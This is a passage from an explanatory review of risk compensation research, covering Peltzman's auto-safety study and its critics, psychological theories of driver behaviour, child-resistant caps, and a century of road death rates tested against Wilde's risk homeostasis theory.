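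Peltzman concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate", and said this was the result he was most confident in. When he separated deaths by type of victim, he inferred from the yearly figures that the standards had saved some car occupants, but that more pedestrians had died and there had been more nonfatal accidents. As a check, he compared American states with different proportions of newer cars on their roads, and again found no sign that the standards had lowered the overall death rate.

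Accounts of the result differ on what happened to drivers. Cafe Hayek's *What Peltzman Found* (2006) describes more crashes but less harm in each, leaving driver deaths about the same, with some evidence of a fall. The Fraser Institute's account says that occupant deaths fell. Peltzman's own wording also varied. In a monograph published the same year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) described the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking", a much milder claim than that drivers had cancelled the whole benefit.

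The milder wording fits Peltzman's evidence better, because the offset he measured combined drivers' reactions with the safety that people would have bought without a law. Some Americans had belts before 1966, and more would have chosen them as they grew richer. If carmakers would have fitted the same equipment anyway, the law would have had no effect on deaths even if no driver changed his behaviour. A death rate that matches the projection is therefore weak evidence of risk compensation. Peltzman's case about behaviour depended on the extra accidents and the extra deaths outside cars, which are much better evidence because a law that merely required what people already wanted would not produce them.

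Peltzman may have hidden some of the reaction by including average speed in his equation. If safer cars had led people to drive faster, his projection for 1972 would already have included the deaths from the extra speed. Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, later avoided this by using legal speed limits, because drivers, not governments, choose how fast they drive. Peltzman still found a complete offset, so his drivers must have become more dangerous mainly in ways other than raising their average speed.

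### The first critics

Economists who distrusted regulation received the study enthusiastically. *Spotlight* (1976), a profile in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, describes a 1975 conference at which forty professors of law and economics discussed it. According to the magazine, their only criticisms were about the limits of statistical work in general, and they broadly agreed that Peltzman had the most reliable figures available for making policy. Peltzman told the magazine that hostility to the study came mainly from "highway safety and Nader types", meaning followers of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader.

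H. C. Joksch, one of the highway safety people, had worked on estimates of how many lives the new equipment could save. In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, a journal exchange (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976), Joksch attacked the statistics and Peltzman replied. Joksch rebuilt the equations for the yearly figures and found them unstable. He thought that Peltzman had picked some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones, and that others moved so closely together that the equation could not separate their effects.

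A hypothetical example shows why this matters so much for a projection. Suppose the death rate fell by 3 percent a year before 1966, while incomes rose steadily. One researcher attributes the fall to a general trend, and another attributes it to rising incomes. Incomes then stop growing. After seven years, the first researcher expects the death rate to have fallen from 100 to 81, and the second expects it still to be 100. If the actual figure is 90, the first will report that regulation raised the death rate by 11 percent, and the second that regulation lowered it by 10 percent. The earlier data can't settle which of them is right, because both researchers' equations fit it equally well.

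Peltzman was in a worse position than either, because he had to estimate seven numbers, one for each influence plus a starting level, from nineteen yearly figures. The large generation born after the war was also reaching driving age during these years, so his results depended heavily on how dangerous he took young drivers to be. Joksch found that Peltzman's conclusions about young drivers disagreed with their actual accident record. He also found that the comparison of states gave different answers from the yearly figures on several important influences, so it could hardly confirm them. He built his own trend model of pedestrian deaths to show how easily such methods go wrong.

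These are strong objections, but they count equally against any firm conclusion from the same data, because an unstable projection could have hidden either a saving of 11,000 lives or a perverse offset.

Leon Robertson, who later debated risk homeostasis with Wilde, wanted to show that Peltzman's conclusion was wrong, not merely unproven. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) rejected Peltzman's assumptions, model and data. He cited other research showing that seat belts and the new designs had substantially reduced deaths among people in crashes. That evidence alone did not contradict Peltzman, who agreed that the devices protected people once they had crashed.

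Robertson's more damaging argument was that Peltzman had grouped motorcyclists with pedestrians as people outside cars. Americans were buying large numbers of motorcycles in those years, which would increase motorcyclist deaths however carefully people drove their cars. Robertson therefore altered Peltzman's model to account for the numbers of cars and motorcycles involved, and removed some of the indirect measures that he thought were distorting the result. The altered model suggested that regulation had reduced deaths, and it showed no sign that regulation had changed the number of pedestrian deaths.

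Since the deaths outside cars were half of Peltzman's evidence about behaviour, this was the most important criticism of the study. But Robertson also made his own choices about which variables to remove, and a model whose results change when someone removes a few variables is weak evidence for either man's view. Peltzman replied to Robertson, as he had to Joksch, but neither exchange ended the argument.

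### Economists try again

John Graham, one of Wilde's first critics, and Steven Garber next reanalyzed Peltzman's figures. They accepted that drivers might react to the standards, but in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation* (1984) they found that his result was quite sensitive to reasonable changes in the equation. Their own analysis of death rates implied that the standards had saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s.

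In the same year, *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) looked for the reaction directly in yearly data. It found some, so Peltzman had been right that it existed, but the protection the devices gave appeared to "swamp" it. That puts f between −1 and 0 on Evans's scale, and probably nearer to 0. Crandall and Graham thought policymakers should ask how much offsetting there was.

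Graham also used evidence from the gradual replacement of old cars. Cars last for years, so the roads hold a mixture of cars built under different rules, and the death rate should fall gradually as the old ones are scrapped. Using a model that followed this turnover, he estimated that the standards had cut the death rate of car occupants by roughly 30 percent, which suggested that drivers had reacted little, if at all. But the figure covers only occupants, and in the example above, occupant deaths fell by a fifth while total deaths did not fall.

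Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, applied Peltzman's basic model to richer data. This is perhaps the fairest test of the original study, because Garbacz changed less of it than the others did. He found that the standards had greatly reduced deaths, with little or no evidence of offsetting.

Keeler's results were less favourable to the standards. He used figures for 2,627 American counties in both 1970 and 1980, whereas earlier researchers had usually had data for only a few dozen years or states. With two years of data for each county, he could allow for lasting differences between counties, such as a local habit of reckless driving, that would distort a single-year comparison. A statistical test showed that these differences mattered. After allowing for them, he found no significant effect of the safety equipment rules on deaths, which he read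 as some support for Peltzman.

Keeler's finding is rather weak support. A result that is not significant may mean that the rules had no effect, or that their effect could not be detected in the data. By 1980 most cars in every county were new enough to have the required equipment, so Keeler had little variation between counties from which to estimate its effect. His large sample of 2,627 counties helps less than it seems to, because comparing counties with similar cars provides little evidence of what would happen in a county whose cars lacked the equipment.

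Keeler also found that, other things equal, richer counties had fewer deaths in 1970 but more in 1980. Peltzman had said that higher income could reduce deaths, because people can buy safer cars, or increase them, because people are in more of a hurry. If the effect of income can reverse within ten years, an equation fitted to the years up to 1965 is a poor basis for projecting deaths in 1972.

Together, the reanalyses make Peltzman's complete offset hard to defend for people in cars. All but Keeler's found that the standards saved lives, and Garbacz found this using Peltzman's own approach. However, the reanalyses do not show that drivers failed to react, and none gives a very reliable value of f. The rules applied to new cars across the country at once, so there was no similar group of American drivers without them for comparison.

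### Counting the lives saved

Safety researchers meanwhile produced large official and semi-official estimates of deaths prevented. In the *American Journal of Public Health* in 1981, Robertson estimated that the federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths between 1975 and 1978. He compared cars built before and after the rules by the number of deaths they were involved in per mile, including deaths of pedestrians and cyclists. His estimate allows for changes in behaviour, because any extra deaths from more dangerous driving in the newer cars should appear in these figures. But he had to assume that he had dealt adequately with other differences between old and new cars. Old cars have worn parts, and their drivers are often younger and poorer. If he attributed some of their extra crashes to missing safety equipment, his total is too high.

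*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), a report from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, covers a much longer period and puts the total at 613,501 lives saved between 1960 and 2012. The yearly figure rose from 115 in 1960, when a few people used lap belts, to 27,621 in 2012, which was more than the number of people who died in cars and light trucks that year. The count includes equipment that carmakers fitted before any rule required it, so it measures the effect of the technology rather than the law.

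Kahane estimated the number of lives saved by working backwards from actual deaths. For example, if belts prevent 45 percent of the deaths that would otherwise occur in crashes, and 100 people die while wearing them, then about 182 would have died in the same crashes without belts. The belts therefore saved about 82 people. The agency applied this method to all the devices together, using its published estimates of how well each one works.

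Counting deaths "in the same crashes" means assuming that belts did not change how people drove. If wearing belts had led those drivers to have 10 percent more crashes, there would have been fewer crashes without belts, about 165 people would have died, and the true saving would be 65. If drivers had offset the belts completely, the true saving would be zero. The calculation gives 82 in every case because it starts from crashes that have already happened. The method therefore sets f at 0 for devices that protect people in a crash, and cannot test whether that is right. It works better for devices meant to prevent crashes, if the researchers judged them by how often the cars that had them crashed, because any change in driving would affect that number too.

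Robertson later made a much larger tally that also included better roads. When ISHN, a trade magazine on workplace safety, reported it, he said that even he was surprised by the total, and defended it by citing the percentage effectiveness of each measure. This relies on the same assumption as Kahane's count. The magazine also reports that only about 15 percent of people wore seat belts before states began to require it, so most drivers in the years Peltzman studied had neither the protection of a belt nor any false confidence it might give them. Low belt use alone may have made the engineers' prediction for those years too high, without any change in how people drove.

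The long fall in the death rate does not settle the matter either. Kahane gives 28,183 deaths among people in cars and light trucks in 1960 and 21,696 in 2012, while the distance driven quadrupled, so deaths per mile fell by 81 percent. The long-run average decline of 3 percent a year would produce a 79 percent drop over those 52 years, and the rate had been falling at about that pace for decades before 1966. Better cars may have kept the improvement going as other sources of it ran out, or it may have continued for other reasons. Kahane credits only part of the improvement to safety technology.

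Maheshri and Winston would reject most of this research. They argue that studies of crashes alone miss the drivers who avoided crashing, and that the resulting estimates are no use for policy. They are right about the missing drivers, which are the weakness in Kahane's count, but they go too far in calling the estimates useless. A driver's chance of dying on a trip is the chance of a crash multiplied by the chance of dying in it. Crash data can help estimate the second number, while the dispute over behaviour is about the first. If belts cut deaths per crash by 45 percent and drivers have 20 percent more crashes, they still die 34 percent less often. Working out the actual effect of belts requires both numbers.

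To cancel the benefit of a device that prevents 45 percent of deaths in crashes, drivers would have to respond to it by crashing 82 percent more often. To cancel the benefit of everything in Kahane's count for 2012, they would have to have more than twice as many potentially fatal crashes as they would in cars with no safety equipment. A smaller increase could offset part of the benefit without anyone noticing, but one that large ought to be obvious in ordinary crash statistics and insurance claims. The danger to pedestrians is harder to dismiss this way, because even a 10 percent rise in crashes would kill many of them and would be easy to miss among all the other changes on the roads.

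In a 2016 interview, Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said that if an undergraduate handed it in now as a term paper, he would ask her to redo it. He still thought it had given a provocative answer to a good question. He said his critics accepted the basic theory that people offset safety measures and disagreed only about how much they do so in particular cases. That is true of Crandall and Graham, but Robertson had rejected both the theory and the numbers. Peltzman also complained that people thought he opposed seat belts, which he called ridiculous, and said he had never told anyone not to wear one.

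## Accounts in which the reaction depends on the measure

Peltzman thought that he and his critics disagreed only about how much people offset particular measures. Some psychologists and safety researchers go further and doubt that a single law describes how people react to all safety measures. They expect people to react strongly to some measures and not at all to others, and they try to predict the reaction from what a measure does and what people notice about it.

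In the economic model, a driver on an ordinary trip weighs the time she saves against the likelihood and consequences of a crash. Evans doubts this, because people will wait for a slow lift when the stairs would be quicker, and then stroll to their cars. He also doubts that a drunk driver speeds up in the small hours to get home three minutes sooner. If most drivers aren't weighing the risk of a crash, something else must control how fast they go.

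### Drivers who feel no risk

In 1976 the Finnish psychologists Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala proposed that drivers normally perceive no risk at all. In *The zero-risk theory and overtaking decisions*, they write that drivers want to reach their destinations and also have "extra motives", such as enjoying speed, showing off and competing. Drivers satisfy these motives only as far as they can without feeling any risk of an accident.

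Summala used a bend in the road as an example. The driver knows roughly how fast her car can take the bend, and she stays far enough below that speed to feel perfectly safe. But the true limit varies with rain, grit and worn tyres, and her own speed varies a little too. Suppose the true limit averages 80 km/h, and the gap between it and her speed follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 km/h. If she drives the bend twice a day and aims for 60 km/h, she will skid about once in 32,000 passes, or once in 43 years. If she aims for 65 km/h, she will skid about once in 740 passes, or once a year.

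For months, though, both speeds would feel equally safe, because nothing would go wrong at either. Each safe pass would encourage her to go slightly faster the next time. Summala and Näätänen think this is how experienced drivers come to leave margins that are too short. Driving becomes a habit, their threshold for fear rises, and they make dangerous manoeuvres without noticing the danger.

Unlike Wilde's driver, the zero-risk driver has no accepted level of risk to return to. She wants to drive fast for reasons other than risk, and only fear holds her back. The theories therefore lead to different remedies. Wilde wanted to change how much risk people accept, whereas Summala wanted enforced speed limits, because drivers cannot safely find the right speed for a bend by trial and error.

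The zero-risk model also implies that drivers will react differently to different measures. Suppose a new road surface raises the average limit on the bend to 90 km/h. If the driver senses the whole improvement, she takes the bend at 70 and skids as often as before, so the safety gain is completely offset. If she senses only half of it, she goes at 65 and hardly ever skids. An airbag should make no difference to her speed. In the economic model, it matters to a driver because it reduces the harm from a crash, but a driver who sees no chance of crashing has no reason to care about that reduction.

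### Learning to brake late

The psychologist Ray Fuller built on Wilde's theory and the zero-risk model in *A Conceptualization of Driving Behaviour as Threat Avoidance* (1984). He treated driving as a series of threats, meaning signs that something unpleasant may be about to happen. A driver approaching a parked bus, for example, knows that a child might step out from behind it. She can slow down at once, which will certainly delay her a little, or keep going and brake only if a child appears. Her choice depends on how each option has turned out before.

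Usually no child appears, so the driver who kept going saves time without harm and becomes more likely to do it again. Fuller thought drivers might learn in this way to delay slowing down, although the later they respond to a real hazard, the more likely they are to crash.

In Fuller's account, drivers try to avoid nasty moments rather than compare the danger with a level they accept. A safety measure changes their driving only if it changes how often those moments happen. If a council cuts back a hedge at a junction, drivers soon find that they can approach faster without a fright. They learn nothing from a stronger car roof, because it makes no difference to any trip that ends safely. The weakness of this account is that the reaction depends on what each driver has learned, which researchers seldom know. Fuller admits in *Predicting what a driver will do* that the principles are simple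 but that in practice the influences on a driver can be "remarkably complex".

### Keeping the task manageable

In *Towards a general theory of driver behaviour* (2005), Fuller later proposed a simpler rule, that drivers keep the difficulty of driving within limits they are comfortable with, mainly by choosing their speed. In his account, driving gets harder as its demands approach the driver's capability, and she loses control if they exceed it. Traffic, bends and speed raise the demands, while tiredness or distraction lowers capability.

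An earlier experiment of his, which Evans describes, fits this well. Twelve army drivers each followed another truck for 11 hours a day on four consecutive days. As they grew drowsy and exhausted, they left longer gaps behind the truck in front. Evans also cites a 1954 study in which observers rode in long-haul trucks and counted 11 near accidents in the first hour of driving, four in the fifth and one in the ninth. But the drivers knew someone was watching, which may have kept them unusually alert, and traffic may have been lighter later in the trips.

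This is a form of homeostasis, but drivers regulate difficulty instead of risk, and risk can change while difficulty stays the same. A motorway at 110 km/h may be no harder to drive on than a country lane at 60, but it is safer because it has no junctions or oncoming traffic. If a country's traffic moves from lanes to motorways, deaths can fall a long way while drivers find the task as hard as before.

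Difficulty is also easier to study than accepted risk, although drivers may not separate the two. When Fuller and colleagues later showed people films of roads at different speeds, ratings of difficulty and felt risk rose closely together, so it is hard to tell which one drivers regulate. The same people estimated the chance of a crash at about zero until the speed became quite high, as Näätänen and Summala would have expected.

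Koornstra (1991), in *System theory and individual risk*, tried to reconcile the rival theories. He assumed that excitement and saved time draw people towards risk, while fear drives them away from it. His model reduces to Wilde's theory without the fear and to threat avoidance without the attraction. With both, people are indifferent to changes in risk within a certain range, so a small improvement in safety would bring no immediate change in behaviour, while a large one might. Koornstra also expected people to get used to safer roads and gradually become less willing to accept danger, so that casualty rates would go on falling. He derived this from general theories of motivation and perception, and it needs evidence from drivers.

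### Evans's 24 comparisons

Evans's 1991 chapter reviews 24 changes to cars, roads, laws and driving conditions, and compares the effect of each on safety with the engineering estimate. Some were expected to make driving safer and others more dangerous. He found effects ranging from larger than expected to the opposite of what was expected. If drivers always restored the old level of risk, none of the 24 changes should have had a net effect on safety.

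Despite this variety, Evans saw some patterns. Drivers react to changes that they can feel and use, such as better handling, tyre grip or headlights. They use part of the benefit to drive faster or relax, so he expected such changes to improve safety by less than engineers predict. Drivers also take more care when conditions are worse. They slow down and leave longer gaps when they have passengers to distract them, and the risk of death and serious injury is lower on slippery roads than on dry ones, although there may be more crashes.

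Evans found no measurable reaction to changes that drivers could not notice. He also found little sign of a reaction to measures that affect only how badly people are hurt, even highly visible ones such as seat belts and motorcycle helmets. His explanation comes from criminology, where the chance of getting caught usually deters people more than the severity of the punishment. He argues that a likely $20 fine does more to control speed than a remote chance of death. He accepts that people would drive very carefully in a car packed with dynamite that would explode at the slightest bump, but only because death would then be a real possibility on every trip.

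Evans thought drivers were unlikely to have reacted much to the equipment that the American standards required, because most of it was hidden from them or did nothing until a crash. This is another reason to doubt Peltzman's result.

The survey is limited as evidence, partly because Evans chose the comparisons and often had to judge where they belonged. He called his placing of fatigue and distraction "little more than a guess". His finding about hidden measures is close to a truism, since people can hardly respond to something they don't know about. A measure that drivers can feel usually also helps them avoid crashes, so it is hard to tell from the survey which of these features matters. Testing a road surface that gripped better but looked and felt the same as the old one would help to separate them.

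Vrolix credits Lund and O'Neill (1986) with first suggesting that drivers would react more to crash-avoidance measures than to injury-reduction measures, because crash-avoidance measures often give drivers immediate feedback. If they are right, drivers should not react to the improved surface until they discover its grip for themselves. Vrolix also reports that Harless and Hoffer (2003) found stronger support for offsetting when drivers used studded tyres or when the weather or light changed, and little or none for injury-reduction measures.

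### Hedlund's four conditions

In his 2000 lecture, Hedlund turned such observations into a checklist for people planning safety measures. Compensation is unlikely, he argued, if people don't notice a measure, if it doesn't affect them physically or mentally, if they have no reason to change their behaviour, or if someone else tightly controls what they do. The table applies his conditions to a widened country road and a shatterproof windscreen. The windscreen example comes from *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence*, which contrasts shatterproof windscreens with better brakes.

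| Condition | Widened road | Shatterproof windscreen |
|---|---|---|
| Do drivers notice it? | Yes, at a glance | Rarely, because it looks like ordinary glass |
| Does it affect them? | Yes, steering is easier and oncoming cars pass further away | Not until something hits the glass |
| Does it give them a reason to change? | Yes, they can save time more comfortably | No, it does nothing to make a faster trip easier |
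| Are they free to change? | Yes, unless the police enforce a low speed limit | Yes |

The road meets all four conditions and the windscreen meets only the last, so a planner should expect drivers to speed up on the road but not to react to the windscreen. Hedlund advised planners to choose measures that score low on at least one condition. Speed cameras on the new stretch would do this by taking away much of the drivers' freedom to react.

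Norwegian researchers developed a similar list. Bjoernskau points out in *Hypotheses on risk compensation* that people need an opportunity to change their behaviour as well as a motive. Elvik, whose list Vrolix summarises, expected people to react more when the engineering change was larger and when they had already adapted to the danger. Drivers who slow down because a road is narrow, for example, will probably speed up when it is widened. Their earlier caution also made the road look safer in the accident record than it was.

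None of these lists predicts how large a reaction will be, and people can disagree about whether a measure meets the conditions. Campaigners both for and against cycle helmet laws have quoted Hedlund's lecture to support their case. The lists are most useful for ruling out compensation, since a measure that nobody notices clearly fails the first condition.

### When people feel safer than they are

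People may also react to safety that a measure only seems to provide. The psychologist Klebelsberg, whose model Vrolix describes, distinguished how safe a situation is from how safe people feel in it. In his account, a measure helps when it raises actual safety more than the feeling of safety, and does harm when it raises the feeling more. In the economic model, a driver who speeds up in a safer car gains from doing so, whereas someone with a false sense of security unknowingly takes on danger and may gain nothing.

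Painted pedestrian crossings are the best-known example. Evans blamed a false sense of security for the doubled casualty rate that Herms found there. In Herms's counts, drivers hit an average of one person every 11 years at each painted crossing, so someone could use the same crossing for years without seeing anything to correct a mistaken belief that it was safe.

But the paint may not have caused all, or even most, of the difference. Engineers tend to paint crossings where people have trouble getting across, often on wide, busy roads. Older people, who walk more slowly and are more likely to die if a car hits them, may also go out of their way to use a painted crossing. In Herms's figures, about one in ten of the people hit died at each kind of crossing, which gives little sign that injuries were more severe at painted ones. That doesn't rule out a difference in how often drivers hit people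 of different ages.

Charles Zegeer and colleagues later made a better comparison for the Federal Highway Administration, using 1,000 painted crossings and 1,000 similar unpainted ones in 30 US cities. They found no significant difference in pedestrian crashes on two-lane roads, but on busy roads with several lanes, crossings with only paint for protection had a higher crash rate than unpainted ones. So Herms was probably right that painted crossings can have more crashes, but only on some kinds of road.

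Zegeer's team also found a cause that doesn't require careless pedestrians. On a multi-lane road, a car that has stopped at a crossing can hide the pedestrian from a driver coming up in the next lane. This happens more at painted crossings because drivers are more likely to stop there. A pedestrian who leaned out to check the next lane would be safer, so misplaced trust may still play a part. However, Richard Knoblauch and colleagues watched people at 11 sites before and after crossings were painted there and found no sign that pedestrians had become less careful. Traffic at those sites was fairly slow, so the result may not hold on the roads where Zegeer's team found the problem.

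A safety measure can also backfire because people use it in ways its designers didn't intend. In Israel, some traffic lights blink green for the last two or three seconds to warn drivers that the signal is about to change. Evans reports that Hakkert and Mahalel (1978) found more crashes after engineers introduced the blinking. He suspects that drivers used the warning to try to get through before the red light, and that some then changed their minds and braked, so the car behind ran into them.

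Designers can also make people feel less safe than they are. Evans cites a road where Denton (1973) tested painted bars spaced closer and closer together. The bars made drivers think they were going faster than they were, so they slowed down and had fewer crashes.

### Child-resistant caps

Kip Viscusi claimed in 1984 to have found a similar false sense of security in American homes. The United States had required child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles since 1972. Viscusi found no clear sign that the caps had made aspirin poisonings fall faster than they already were, while poisonings from other painkillers, which did not yet require such caps, had risen. He estimated that the rule was causing about 3,500 extra poisonings a year among children under five. He thought the caps had led parents to take less care with medicines in general, which he called the "lulling effect".

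Parents could easily have expected too much of the caps. People often called them childproof, but a package could pass the American test even if a fifth of the children opened it. A parent who stopped locking the medicine cupboard would also have given children access to every other bottle in it, and a count of aspirin poisonings alone would not include poisonings from those bottles.

Some of Viscusi's evidence can be explained without a false sense of security. Americans were buying much more of the other painkillers in the 1970s, so poisonings from them would probably have risen even if parents had been as careful as ever. His estimate therefore depends on how well he allowed for the extra sales. Some adults also leave the new caps off because they are awkward to open. This change in behaviour makes the caps less useful, but these adults may know that an open bottle is dangerous.

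Critics reply that the caps have saved lives. By one early American estimate, more than 700 children had escaped death from aspirin and prescription drugs since the packaging law. In Canada, poisoning deaths among people under 20 fell by 47 percent over the 35 years after 1962. But Canadian deaths from other kinds of injury fell by roughly as much, so the caps can't account for the whole fall in poisoning deaths.

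Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, produced better evidence in 1996. He compared children's deaths from prescription medicines with the number expected from earlier trends and other influences, and estimated that child-resistant packaging had cut the death rate by up to 45 percent. This makes it hard to believe Wilde's claim that the packaging had failed. It doesn't directly refute Viscusi, who studied different products and counted poisonings, most of which children survive. The caps probably prevent many deaths from the medicines they are used on, but it hasn't been shown whether they also make parents careless with other products.

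### The case against the claim from injury prevention

Injury prevention developed around the idea that injuries are predictable and preventable, so understandably many of its researchers dislike risk homeostasis, a theory in which most safety measures fail. In 1998 Brian O'Neill and Allan Williams of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety wrote that it had "no credence as a theory" and almost no evidence behind it. They complained that Wilde cited a study suggesting that drivers with airbags were more aggressive, but ignored the many studies that found fewer deaths among these drivers.

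Leon Robertson and the epidemiologist Barry Pless argued against Wilde in the debate published by Wilde and colleagues. Like Slovic and Fischhoff, they said that drivers experience crashes too rarely to keep their risk constant. They added that casinos and lotteries show how poorly people understand probability.

They also suggested a test. If drivers wanted to keep their risk constant, those with airbags should stop wearing seat belts, and they don't. Habit and the law may explain this, and drivers could still compensate in other ways, such as following more closely. But it shows that people don't give up one protection whenever they gain another. Pless thinks it more likely that people who take one precaution become more inclined to take others.

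According to the summary of the debate, Robertson and Pless's most compelling argument was that the American death rate for people in cars fell by nearly two thirds per distance travelled between 1964 and 1990. They attributed 90 percent of the fall to changes in vehicles. But the rate would have fallen by 55 percent anyway if its long-run decline had continued, and it excludes deaths among pedestrians and cyclists.

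Pless also says that opponents of helmet laws and other strict measures use risk compensation as a smokescreen, and that politicians use it as an excuse to avoid hard decisions. He fears that the idea could discourage research too, since there would be little point in inventing safety measures if people were bound to cancel out their benefits. People do use the argument against safety measures, as opponents of block signals did in the 1870s. But a true claim can also be misused, so this doesn't settle how people respond to safety measures.

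The larger problem with Pless's argument is that he treats risk compensation and risk homeostasis as the same theory. He has written that he doesn't see the point of distinguishing partial from complete compensation, but nearly all his evidence is against complete compensation. If drivers cancelled a third of the benefit of every safety measure, belts and airbags would still save lives, deaths would still fall, and most of the facts he cites would be the same. O'Neill had been more careful in 1986, when he and Lund accepted that drivers might react to measures that help them avoid crashes.

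Even a partial offset can change which measure saves more lives. Suppose a government can afford either to widen some roads, which engineers expect to save 100 lives a year, or to require stronger car doors, which they expect to save 60. If drivers speed up on the wider roads and cancel half the gain, the roads will save only 50. Drivers won't notice the stronger doors, so they will drive as before and the doors will save all 60. A government that ignores how drivers react will choose the roads, and ten more people will die each year than if it had chosen the doors.

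Hedlund took this view. He thought the evidence was overwhelming that people do not cancel the benefit of every safety law, but he warned planners never to assume that behaviour would stay the same. He also said that many measures cannot deliver all the benefits promised. Masliah (2018), in *Risk Compensation*, likewise concludes that people's reactions usually reduce the benefit of road safety measures without eliminating it. Inflated forecasts also help the opponents Pless has in mind. If the government promises that wider roads will save 100 lives and they save 50, those opponents can present a worthwhile measure as a failure.

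## Do accident rates return to a fixed level?

In the year after a new safety measure, it can be hard to tell whether drivers have offset some of its benefit or all of it, but over several decades it should be much easier. If drivers offset a third of every improvement, a country that keeps improving its cars, roads and hospitals will see its death rate fall a long way. If they offset all of every improvement, deaths per hour on the road will stay about the same however much the country spends, unless people come to want less risk.

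Only Wilde predicts the second outcome. Economists who follow Peltzman make no fixed long-run prediction, because they think drivers may offset a little or a lot of the safety gain, and rising incomes can push deaths either way. Evans expects deaths to fall, mainly because of measures that drivers can't feel or exploit. Injury-prevention researchers such as Pless expect nearly all of the engineering gain to last. A long, steep fall in deaths per hour would therefore count against Wilde's prediction but not against the others' views.

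### A century of road deaths

The table gives rounded rates from official figures for the United States and Great Britain. The American figure for 2024 is an early estimate.

| Country and year | Road deaths | Deaths per billion vehicle-km | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1921 | 13,253 | 150 | 12 |
| United States, 1937 | 37,819 | 87 | 29 |
| United States, 1972 | 54,589 | 27 | 26 |
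| United States, 2024 | about 39,300 | 7.5 | 12 |
| Great Britain, 1950 | 5,012 | 94 | 10 |
| Great Britain, 1972 | 7,763 | 35 | 14 |
| Great Britain, 2024 | 1,602 | 3 | 2.4 |

Deaths per kilometre fell by about 95 percent in the United States over this period and by about 97 percent in Britain. American deaths per head more than doubled between 1921 and 1937, were still at 26 per 100,000 people in 1972, and then fell by more than half, so that the rate in 2024 was almost the same as in 1921. Those two years alone would seem to support Wilde, but for his theory to fit the whole period, the level of risk people accept would have had to rise a long way and then fall again.

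Deaths per kilometre and deaths per head follow different trends because people travel much further than they used to. Suppose a new motorway halves the danger of each kilometre, and people respond by moving twice as far from work. Deaths per kilometre halve, but deaths per head stay the same. If the motorway is also twice as fast as the old road, commuters spend as long travelling as before, so deaths per hour of travel stay the same too. Whether the motorway counts as a success depends on whether the goal was to let people travel further for the same danger or to reduce deaths. A similar change happened in Britain between 1950 and 1972, when deaths per kilometre fell by more than 60 percent and deaths per head rose by about 40 percent.

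Smeed had found a pattern of this kind by 1949. His formula estimates yearly road deaths per person as 0.0003 times the cube root of vehicles per person. If vehicles per person increase eightfold, deaths per person double and deaths per vehicle fall to a quarter. In a master's thesis in psychology, *A Simulated Driving Test of Wilde's Risk Homeostasis Theory*, Jackson (1991) points out that this closely resembles Wilde's theory, in which people travel further as each kilometre becomes safer.

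Smeed's formula worked well for a long time. It gives about 25 deaths per 100,000 Americans in 1972, when the actual figure was 26. For 2024 it gives about 28 in the United States and 26 in Britain, more than double the actual American rate and over ten times the British one. Other rich countries also departed from the formula. According to *Policies and programs for road safety in developing India*, deaths per head began to fall in most of the rich world in the early 1970s, and the decline reached 60 percent in Canada and 25 to 50 percent in most European countries.

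Wilde's own prediction is about losses per hour on the road. Hours are harder to measure than population or distance, but if the time each person spends on the road stays the same, deaths per hour change by the same percentage as deaths per head. British travel surveys have found since the early 1970s that people travel for about an hour a day. Deaths per head fell by 83 percent between 1972 and 2024, so deaths per hour must have fallen by roughly as much. The surveys include some train journeys and now cover only England, but neither limitation could explain such a large fall.

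A rough check is enough to show that road deaths per hour of travel have not stayed the same in the United States. Between 1972 and 2024, road deaths per person fell by 55 percent, while the distance driven per person rose by about 60 percent. If deaths per hour had stayed the same, the average American would have spent 55 percent less time on the road in 2024 than in 1972 while driving about 60 percent farther, which would require an average speed about three and a half times as high.

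Wilde's theory covers injuries, damage and other costs as well as deaths, so a fall in deaths needn't mean a fall in total losses. Better hospitals and stronger cars might have turned deaths into injuries. But recorded serious injuries in Britain also fell by more than half over the same years, so non-fatal losses would have had to grow in some other way to make up the difference.

The fall has been uneven. American deaths per kilometre rose by more than a quarter between 2014 and 2021. Deaths increased in 2020 even though the pandemic cut driving by about a tenth. This was partly because people drove faster on the emptier roads. The rate began to fall again after 2021, and in 2024 it was less than a third of the 1972 rate. Drivers do sometimes become more dangerous, but this has not come close to cancelling fifty years of improvements.

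### Evans's test and Wilde's reply

Evans (1986), in *Risk Homeostasis Theory and Traffic Accident Data*, took the theory to mean that accidents per hour of driving stay roughly constant whatever engineers do. He compared this claim with a wide range of accident figures, and none of them fitted it. He concluded that the only specific accident data from real roads offered in support of the theory refuted it. He accepted that drivers could collectively cancel the whole benefit of a safety measure, but found that this wasn't particularly common.

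Evans reported in a 1991 chapter that American deaths per unit of distance were over 900 percent higher in 1921 than in 1988. If cars averaged 30 km/h in 1921, they would have had to average more than 300 km/h in 1988 for deaths per hour of driving to be the same. He also found that deaths per unit of distance were over 800 percent higher on some rural main roads than on urban Interstates, the American motorways. A driver who averages 60 km/h on the rural road would need to average 540 km/h on the Interstate to face the same risk per hour.

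The comparison of roads is a fair test of one of Wilde's claims. As Jackson explains, Wilde deduced that drivers should go more slowly on stretches with more accidents per kilometre, so that the risk per hour is equal. Drivers may well slow down on such stretches, but no one slows down nearly enough to equalise the risk. Counting all crashes instead of deaths would reduce some of the differences in hourly risk between roads and increase others, but Evans thought it inconceivable that it could eliminate them.

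Evans also explains why drivers can't even out the danger over a trip. Junctions are far more dangerous than the road between them, and most drivers must know this. But they can do little to make junctions as safe as the rest of the road, just as a pilot can do little to make landing as safe as cruising at 35,000 feet. Replacing a road full of junctions with a motorway removes the most dangerous parts of the trip.

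Still, the differences between roads do not refute every version of the theory, because people might accept a certain amount of risk over a whole trip or a whole year, however it is spread across roads. A new motorway would then save no lives in the long run only if people drove more hours or took more risks elsewhere. The change over time is stronger evidence because it covers all the roads that people use.

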